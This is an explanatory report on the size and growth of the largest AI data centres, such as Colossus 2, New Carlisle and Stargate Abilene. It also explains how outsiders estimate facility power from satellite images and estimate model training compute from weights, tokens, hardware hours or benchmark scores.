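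Epoch's estimates look more accurate in direct comparisons. In the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right, and in the others they were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value. But the model's errors were larger at first, and Epoch used the reference data to tune it, so these comparisons partly test the model on the data it was tuned with. Some of the reference values are also estimates. The factor of 1.4 is therefore a safer guide to the model's error.

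An outsider can narrow the uncertainty by comparing several independent sources. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 gigawatts (GW). Epoch noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The machines turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat than a cooling tower with fans of the same size. The same confusion might have gone unnoticed if it had made a small site look like a plausible medium-sized one.

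### The dispute over Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Musk posted on X that Colossus 2, which he called the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", was operational and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch posted that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May. Epoch said it lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs (the NVIDIA generation that includes the GB200) at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by Tom's Hardware, puts the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW. The article includes no reply from Musk or xAI. 3DTested (2026) also carries the article, along with both posts.

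Even allowing for the method's uncertainty, the site had too little cooling for the 550,000 GPUs that Musk claimed. At 1.9 kilowatts each, they would need about 1,050 MW for their servers alone, three times the estimated cooling capacity. The specifications allow the true capacity to be at most double the estimate, which would still be only 700 MW.

Later pictures also support Epoch's side. The table is based on the dated record in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The last column shows IT power multiplied by the default peak PUE of 1.4.

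| Date | What the pictures showed | IT power | Total facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | Batteries and gas turbines apparently connected; chillers for about 200 MW already in place | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | One array of large fans almost complete, two more under construction | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW | 686 MW |
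| 15 June 2026 | Enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT equipment | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

On these figures, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of total power between early April and mid-June, which fits Epoch AI's forecast of May. Epoch's earlier forecast of February, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), was too optimistic. Musk gave a figure of 1.5 GW for April, but Epoch's August 2026 update projected that the site would reach that much IT power in early 2027.

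SpaceX has since published figures in a filing that are hard to reconcile with Musk's post. It reports a first cluster of 210 MW and a second of 220 MW at Colossus 2, a total of 430 MW. On 1 June 2026, it was still expecting the next phase, of more than 400 MW, to become fully operational. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing, so these figures are more trustworthy than a post on X. SpaceX does claim a gigawatt as of 31 March in the filing, but for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. It calculated this figure by multiplying the number of *installed* GPUs by the power each can draw, and it states that the result does not represent actual consumption.

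Even that combined gigawatt is hard to reproduce. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older site at 340 MW of IT power. Adding the 490 MW at Colossus 2 in early April gives 830 MW. The total may fall short because SpaceX had installed some chips by the end of March that it couldn't yet run.

Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW for June seems to be based on SpaceX's own numbers, so it isn't an independent check on the company. SpaceX's three figures for server power add up to 830 MW, and multiplying that by 1.14 gives 946 MW. Epoch AI seems to have used the pictures to judge when, and whether, the site could support those numbers. The results were close, with enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT equipment and enough generating capacity for about 900 MW.

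Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects, also counted turbines, and estimated that about 59 were on site in mid-May 2026, with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support about 930 MW of IT power. Cleanview also found a state permit from March for 41 permanent generators with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW, none of which had been installed. Someone who relied on the permit alone would have reached a total close to Cleanview's estimate, but by counting generators that were not on site.

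The cooling method had a better test at Colossus 2, where the estimates were made before the company published its numbers. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site on 22 August 2025 and estimated that they provided roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch counted 121 chillers in a picture from 8 September and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX's filing later gave 110,000 processors and 210 MW, which is a very good result for the method unless someone at xAI had told SemiAnalysis what to expect.

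In January, by contrast, the reported 350 MW of cooling was well above the 239 MW of IT power that Epoch now gives for that month, because builders can install cooling before the chips it will serve. Cooling capacity limits how much computing a site can run, so it can show that a claim is too high, as it did here, but not that the halls are full.

### What the method misses

Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power, but for now it is an exception to the rule that cooling is hard to hide. This exception would matter more if governments used satellites to verify an agreement on AI, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends, because a country could copy the design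 to conceal a site.

Outsiders can also miss sites below 100 MW, because these attract less news coverage and some occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings that look like their neighbours. Epoch acknowledges that together these smaller sites could hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

An ordinary photograph also doesn't show how much electricity a site is using. An analyst can count the fans but can't tell how fast they are turning, and a half-idle data centre looks the same as a busy one. Heat would be a better sign. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a data centre is running. The American guide also mentions HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 that records heat with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. That is sharp enough to pick out a warm building, but estimating megawatts from the heat would need a separate method.

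The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and electricity consumption of the chips are hard to determine from them. According to the guide, pictures can still verify construction and give a rough idea of capacity. Colossus 2 supports both views, since pictures were enough to discredit the claim of a gigawatt, but the detailed chip counts that Epoch now relies on came from the company.

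An outsider may not know who uses the chips, because companies often keep secret who rents a particular site and how much of it each customer uses. An outsider also cannot see whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Other trackers, and how much of the world they cover

SemiAnalysis also uses satellite pictures, but it sells its data centre model to companies that want forecasts of construction or energy use. Outsiders can check the results it chooses to publish, such as the chiller count in Memphis, but not the full model or its record of errors. That is a serious drawback for public debate, even if the paid estimates are better.

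The American guide is more useful for identifying equipment than for calculating power, for which it refers readers to Epoch. Its author had also worked on Epoch's database, so the guide is not a fully independent check. It reports that Epoch's estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and calls this consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would have been consistent with almost any figure the company was likely to publish.

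The guide's analysis of the Colossus 1 substations is more informative. The local utility had published a satellite image that labelled one planned substation as 150 MW. Another substation on the site was about the same size, so the guide's author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility had announced that it would deliver an additional 150 MW there. Images from above also helped residents hold xAI to its permits. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, although according to the guide the permits on offer covered only 15. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

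Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It calculates this share by comparing the capacity at the sites it tracks with an estimate of all AI chips sold. In November 2025, when the database held 13 American sites, the share was about 15 per cent. The database now includes sites abroad, but most are still in the United States, and with some exceptions it leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

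The interval means that data centres outside the database could hold anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. This makes the database a weak basis for claims about the world total or any one country's share. It is more dependable for the very largest sites, because a gigawatt data centre would be very hard to build without a journalist, permit office or satellite analyst noticing.

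## How large are the largest AI data centres, and how fast are they growing?

In early November 2026, the largest known AI data centre by IT power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. Colossus 2 already had the highest computing speed, and by the end of the month it also had the most IT power. The table shows the top five in Epoch AI's database at that point. The last column is speed divided by power.

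| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

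New Carlisle has less computing capacity than its power suggests because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which give it about as much computing per megawatt as a site full of H100s. Colossus 2 uses NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 chips and gets about 50% more per megawatt. Amazon's next 14 buildings at New Carlisle should narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects that they will hold Trainium3 chips and add 928,000 H100-equivalents on 888 MW, or about 1,045 per megawatt.

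New Carlisle's brief lead by power is also uncertain. Epoch AI counts two of its buildings as operational from 19 October, based on a rule of thumb about how long Amazon takes to start operating a building after finishing its roof. The latest high-resolution picture, from 3 June, shows unfinished cooling units and generators around them. Without those buildings, the site would have had 910 MW and ranked second. Since a power estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the order of adjacent sites in the table is unreliable, but the twofold difference between the first and the fifth is probably real.

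The largest planned sites are roughly twice the size of today's:

| Site | Projected IT power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, but the projected dates can still slip. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 800,000 H100-equivalents that month, and it now puts the date in October. It expected Prometheus to reach a million by 1 October, but the site was still at 770,000 two months later, because of either a delay or a corrected estimate. Abilene reached a million in November, roughly on schedule.

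### How fast the record has risen

The record for computing speed at a single site has changed hands eight times since August 2024. The figures up to May 2026 come from Epoch AI's June analysis, and the last two come from its later estimates for Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
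| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| End of November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the ten records it had by June and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. Because the records were few and each was uncertain, it repeated the fit 1,000 times, altering the data at random within their likely errors. Most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Extended to the end of November, the original curve gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Colossus 2 had by then.

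Electrical power has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3 times a year. If speed grows faster than power, each megawatt must be doing more computing:

growth in speed ÷ growth in power = 2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) ≈ 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

This figure is rough because the two records can belong to different sites with different chips, as they did in early November. It also depends on how fast speed has grown, which is uncertain. If speed grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, efficiency would not have improved, and if it grew by 5.1, efficiency would have more than doubled each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives better support for the 1.4. It measured efficiency system by system between 2019 and 2025 and found that it improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, nearly all of it from newer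 chips. On either estimate, companies have got most of their extra speed by using more electricity.

### An earlier forecast, one year in

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also covers a longer period, following 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about half of it from using more chips and half from faster ones. Their power needs doubled every year, and their hardware cost nearly doubled. In early 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine that needed 13 MW. Six years later it was Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW.

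The paper then extended these trends to 2030. By mid-June 2026 reality was well ahead:

| | Extrapolation for June 2026 | Colossus 2, mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 600 MW | 1,324 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,112,000 |
| AI chips | 300,000 | at least 440,000 |

The extrapolation had a system of a gigawatt and a million H100-equivalents in June 2027, so Colossus 2 was about a year early. (The paper calculates H100-equivalents from 16-bit speed, but this makes little difference for NVIDIA's chips.)

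The largest data centres' lead over the paper's projection may not last. The paper projects 2 GW for June 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should need about 2.7 GW including cooling, if Microsoft finishes on time. At one doubling a year, that is a lead of only about five months. Measured from Colossus 2's current 1,246 MW of IT power, the power record would take about 21 months to double, twice as long as it has recently. Growth in computing speed should slow less because the next chips do more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would mean a doubling in about ten months.

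The paper's best-known forecast is for a leading system in 2030 with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. The paper describes the chips and money as feasible but the power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, as doubtful, and predicts that companies will spread training over several sites instead. No planned site comes near 9 GW. This is limited evidence against the forecast, because developers have taken sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction of a site for 2030 may not have started yet.

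### Chips sold worldwide

The size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to how much AI computing exists in total. Measuring the total requires counting chips and distinguishing the number sold in a given period from the number in existence.

The flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but can't distinguish them from chance. They may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales by July 2026.

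The stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. If the stock was 100 units at the end of 2024, it grew by 200 units in 2025 to reach 300. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the stock will grow by another 500 units to 800, about 2.7 times its level a year earlier. If chip sales instead stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still grow by two-thirds in 2026, from 300 to 500 units, and it would keep growing for at least a few years.

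Even the largest site holds only a small part of the world's AI computing power. At the end of March 2026, New Carlisle was the largest, with about 690,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 3 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than Colossus 2 contains. A company's computing power can also grow faster than that of any one building. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

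Measuring computing capacity in H100-equivalents may understate its growth for some purposes. When Epoch AI accounted for memory and the links between chips, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit processing speed alone.

### How far behind is China?

Some people have cited Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia as a measure of China's disadvantage. In early November Epoch AI estimated its speed at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2 has since grown, so the figure is now about 5.5 per cent.

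The gap comes from both power and chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, 14 per cent of Colossus 2's power. Its Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips provide about 40 per cent as much computing per megawatt as NVIDIA's current chips, with which the same buildings could hold around 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 by early 2028, when the largest American site may have millions.

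But Horinger is smaller than Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre, which had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 according to Epoch AI's own data. Comparing single sites also exaggerates the national gap. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That ratio of about seven to one is large, but much smaller than the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger.

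Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production increases. But over the same period, NVIDIA's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that NVIDIA's lead in total computing output would shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

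The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of about a gigawatt at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. It would have at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, used for inference rather than training, according to TechNode (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that partial operation could begin in late 2027 or early 2028 and that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Both articles rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so they are not independent reports. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that a 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, so 160,000 of them would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger.

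### The electricity in proportion

Colossus 2 has a total capacity of around 1,740 MW, including cooling. At typical loads it would draw 1,050 to 1,400 MW, more than the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

Data centres still use a modest share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The 2024 figure is equivalent to a constant draw of 47 GW.

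AI's share of data-centre electricity can be estimated from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 GW before any overheads. Multiplying by 2.44 to cover servers, networking and cooling gives about 24 GW at full load, or 15 to 20 GW at typical loads. That would be a third or more of the 2024 data-centre total of 47 GW, but this is probably an overestimate because the chips include those sold in 2025.

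These worldwide percentages matter less to a local utility, which may have to supply a new San Diego at a single address.

### What could slow the building

Announced plans are a poor guide to what will be built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the giant data centres announced in 2025 would need twice as much power as those announced in 2024. The institute, which advises data centre operators, expects companies to build only half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that a quarter of the planned power will be used. This looks slightly too low, because sites that fall short of their planned power will still use some. But even at 40 per cent, most of the planned power would never be used.

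Power seems the most likely obstacle for a single enormous site. At Colossus 2, SpaceX chose to generate its own with gas turbines. It placed them just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI notes may have been to get approval faster. Generating its own power avoids the wait for a full grid connection, but makes the project depend on turbine deliveries and air permits.

Chips are less likely to limit any one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that two million chips would be between 1 and 27 per cent of the world's annual production in 2030. A shortage of chips or memory would limit the world total more than any flagship site, because the companies with the most money could still fill their flagship sites first.

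Whether money will limit growth is harder to judge. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings, which would make them more dependent on investors' confidence. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

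Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion as of June, and that of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion. Both come to about $38 million per megawatt, as does Horinger, so Epoch AI appears to have multiplied each site's capacity by a standard rate rather than separately estimated what each owner paid. At that rate, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion.

Over a longer period, the size of the economy limits this growth. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of GDP by the first quarter of 2026. Three more doublings would take it to 11 per cent. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that unless AI earns far more than it does today.

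The local opposition that the Heatmap survey found could also slow construction, but when a town refuses a permit, the developer usually builds elsewhere. A national moratorium like the one Sanders wants would slow construction far more, though companies could still build abroad.

### In what sense is this unprecedented?

The largest AI data centres concentrate far more computing in one place than anything before them. Colossus 2 is more than 400 times as fast as Summit, the leading AI system in 2019. Growth has also been unusually fast. Between 1994 and 2023, the speed of the fastest machine on the Top500, a long-running list of conventional supercomputers, multiplied by about 1.45 each year. At that rate, the 18-fold rise since August 2024 would have taken nearly eight years instead of a little over two.

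AI data centres are less exceptional in their electricity use. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes around 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces a million tonnes a year draws about 1.6 GW continuously, and a few smelters are larger. Colossus 2 has only just reached this range. A 9 GW site would use more power than any existing industrial facility, but the largest AI data centre now under construction, Fairwater Wisconsin, would need less than a third of that.

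## How do forecasters measure the computing power that trained a model?

The chips in a data centre limit how much arithmetic its users can do, but they don't show how much of it went into training any one model. Developers know that number, and many used to publish it or enough detail for others to work it out, but most of the leading companies have stopped. Outsiders now estimate training compute from what they can learn about a model's design or the hardware used to train it. If they can learn neither, they estimate it from the model's test scores.

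### Counting the operations

Someone who knows how many weights a model has, and how many tokens its developer trained it on, needs only one multiplication:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per weight needed to train on one token. The *forward pass* calculates the prediction, as in inference, with one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2 FLOP. In the *backward pass*, the program works back through the layers, calculating how the error depends on each layer's weights, in order to adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, in order to continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight, which brings the total to 6.

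Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure and rates it as high-precision. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Meta trained Llama mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, so including this work would add around 4 per cent to the estimate.

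The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula to developers who need to know whether the EU's AI Act covers a model. The worked examples in the guidelines show why the number of weights alone is a poor guide to the computing power used. A model with 600 million weights trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10²². Repeated text counts each time it is used, so another developer's 164 passes through 61 billion tokens count as 10 trillion tokens in the formula.

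The formula needs a correction for many large models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In a *mixture of experts*, the designers divide parts of the network into blocks, and a small component selects a few blocks for each token. The other weights aren't used in the arithmetic for that token, so forecasters should put only the active ones into the formula, as Epoch AI does. In 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion weights, 288 billion of them active for any one token, and about 30 trillion training tokens. The active weights give 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's preliminary figure. Using all 2 trillion would give 3.6 × 10²⁶, about seven times too much. If a company reveals only the total size of such a model, outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating the computing power that trained it.

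### Counting chips and hours

The other direct route starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

OpenAI never published these numbers for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. SemiAnalysis reported that year that the company had used about 25,000 A100s (the NVIDIA chip before the H100) for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 per cent of their peak. An A100's 16-bit peak is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 95 days are about 8.2 million seconds. Taking the middle of each range gives:

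25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, based on figures from a SemiAnalysis report. The same report also gives about 280 billion active weights and 13 trillion training tokens, from which the counting formula yields 2.2 × 10²⁵. Because both estimates rely on the same report, their agreement shows only that the report is consistent with itself.

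Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. An error within that range changes the result by less than a factor of two, but some runs fall well outside it. In one of the European Commission's examples, the developer of a model with a billion weights reported 370,000 hours on H100s. The guidelines assume 50 per cent utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the counting formula, using that much computation on a model that small would take 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest training set among the examples. The chips probably ran at far less than half their peak speed, or the hours included other work.

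The estimates for Grok 4 have a milder version of the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, which gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak. Reaching Epoch's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ would take either 57 per cent of the 16-bit peak (higher than usual) or 29 per cent of the 8-bit peak (slightly low). Either is possible. A mismatch of this size isn't surprising, because both the hours and the FLOP rely largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague.

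### Working back from test scores

Anthropic did not publish the design or hardware details of Claude 3 Opus, its largest model of early 2024, so Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from its test scores, a method called *imputation*. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute was known, and read off the compute corresponding to Claude 3 Opus's score. It then took the median across all the benchmarks, which gave an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

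As an invented example, suppose that on one benchmark, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 40 per cent and models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 60 per cent. On the curve through those two points, a score of 65 per cent corresponds to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If two other benchmarks give 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 0.9 × 10²⁵, the estimate is the median, 1.6 × 10²⁵. The method becomes less reliable as scores approach the maximum. On the same curve, an improvement from 60 to 62 per cent raises the estimate by about a quarter, while one from 90 to 92 per cent doubles it.

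Epoch tested the method by hiding the true compute of known models and imputing it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by about five in the worse cases. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, imputation gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴, probably because DeepSeek got unusually good scores for the computation it used. For the Llama model with 405 billion weights, it gave 2.6 × 10²⁵, about a third too low. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do a lot of extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without more training.

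Using imputed figures to explain capability is circular. If a researcher plots Claude 3 Opus's scores against 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model will fit neatly among the others, because that figure was estimated by comparing its scores with theirs. If Anthropic had needed only a third as much computation, thanks to better data or methods, the chart would not show it. Epoch AI therefore marks imputed figures in its database and tells users to leave them out of any analysis of compute and benchmarks.

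Forecasters can partly check an imputed figure against evidence other than test scores. Epoch's table lists an imputed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and quotes Amodei's remark that the model cost "a few $10M's" to train. At about $2 per H100-hour, the rental price Epoch uses for Grok 4, $30 million buys 15 million hours. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, those hours yield 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures agree to within a factor of two, and "a few" is too vague to support a much closer comparison.

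### The most that a site could do

The hardware formula also works for a whole data centre. In mid-June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI converts to 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit format. At an assumed utilisation of 35 per cent, the site could do 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP every second. At that rate, it could repeat the training of Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about seven and a half days, and could do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

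By the end of November, the site had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. By the same calculation, it could then train another Grok 4 in less than six days and do about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. In 16-bit format, the site as it was in June would need about 15 days to train another Grok 4 and could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates of a training run that took place. Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Cursor, a maker of programming tools, share the site, and each may be using its chips to answer customers' questions or run experiments. A single run on all the chips would also need fast links between the buildings and software that could handle hundreds of thousands of chips, some of which would fail every day. SpaceX added the chips in stages, so a run that began in spring had far fewer available.

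A developer can train a larger model than the ceiling for one site suggests, by continuing for longer than 90 days or spreading the work over several sites.

### What belongs in the total

Training used to be mostly a single pass over a large collection of text, and there was little doubt about what to count. Developers now also generate training material with their models and put them through long periods of reinforcement learning. The European Commission's guidelines set out which parts of this work belong in the total for the most powerful models:

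| Computation | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's own weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer builds in | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that fail, or that only teach the staff something | No |
| Testing the model | No |
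| Training a larger model that then teaches this one | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |

The rule for counting rejected samples can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to each problem and the developer trains it only on the best one. Writing a token takes a forward pass, which uses 2 FLOP per weight, and training on a token uses 6. If all the solutions are equally long, each token the developer keeps requires 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 FLOP per weight. Counting only the training would give 6, less than a quarter of the total.

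Much the same applies to reinforcement learning, where most of a model's attempts at a task may fail. The guidelines don't mention these attempts, but their general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the attempts presumably belong in the total. Their computation is also harder to estimate from hardware. When a model generates tokens one after another, the chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory, so they perform far fewer operations per hour than in ordinary training.

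Palazzolo writes in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Outsiders can't convert that into a total without knowing whether "computing power" means chip-hours or operations. Some forum participants assume low utilisation during reinforcement learning and estimate Grok 4's total at closer to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP than 5 × 10²⁶.

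Epoch's conventions also differ from the Commission's. Epoch records fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model in a separate phase, in its own column, so its headline number for a model may be lower than the number EU law requires, even if both are correct.

Leaving out failed experiments makes sense if the total is meant to describe the finished model, since discarded runs contributed nothing to its weights, but it understates the computing used to develop the model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies use a lot of their computing for experiments on training methods before they commit to an expensive run. Two developers can therefore report the same training compute after using very different amounts on experiments.

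The exemption for teachers leaves a larger gap. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a big one, called the teacher. Much of the small model's ability comes from the teacher's computation, but the small model's total includes only the part of that computation used to write private training data for it.

The Commission and Epoch both count every operation equally, whatever its number format, so a rough 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a precise 16-bit one. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training roughly doubles the recorded total for a run of the same length, but the model doesn't necessarily learn twice as much. Some of the growth in published FLOP figures may therefore come from less precise arithmetic.

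### The largest known training runs

The estimates below come from Epoch AI. They look equally precise on the page, but their foundations are very different.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Test scores |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports about hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published weights and tokens |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with related models |
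| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware and company statements |
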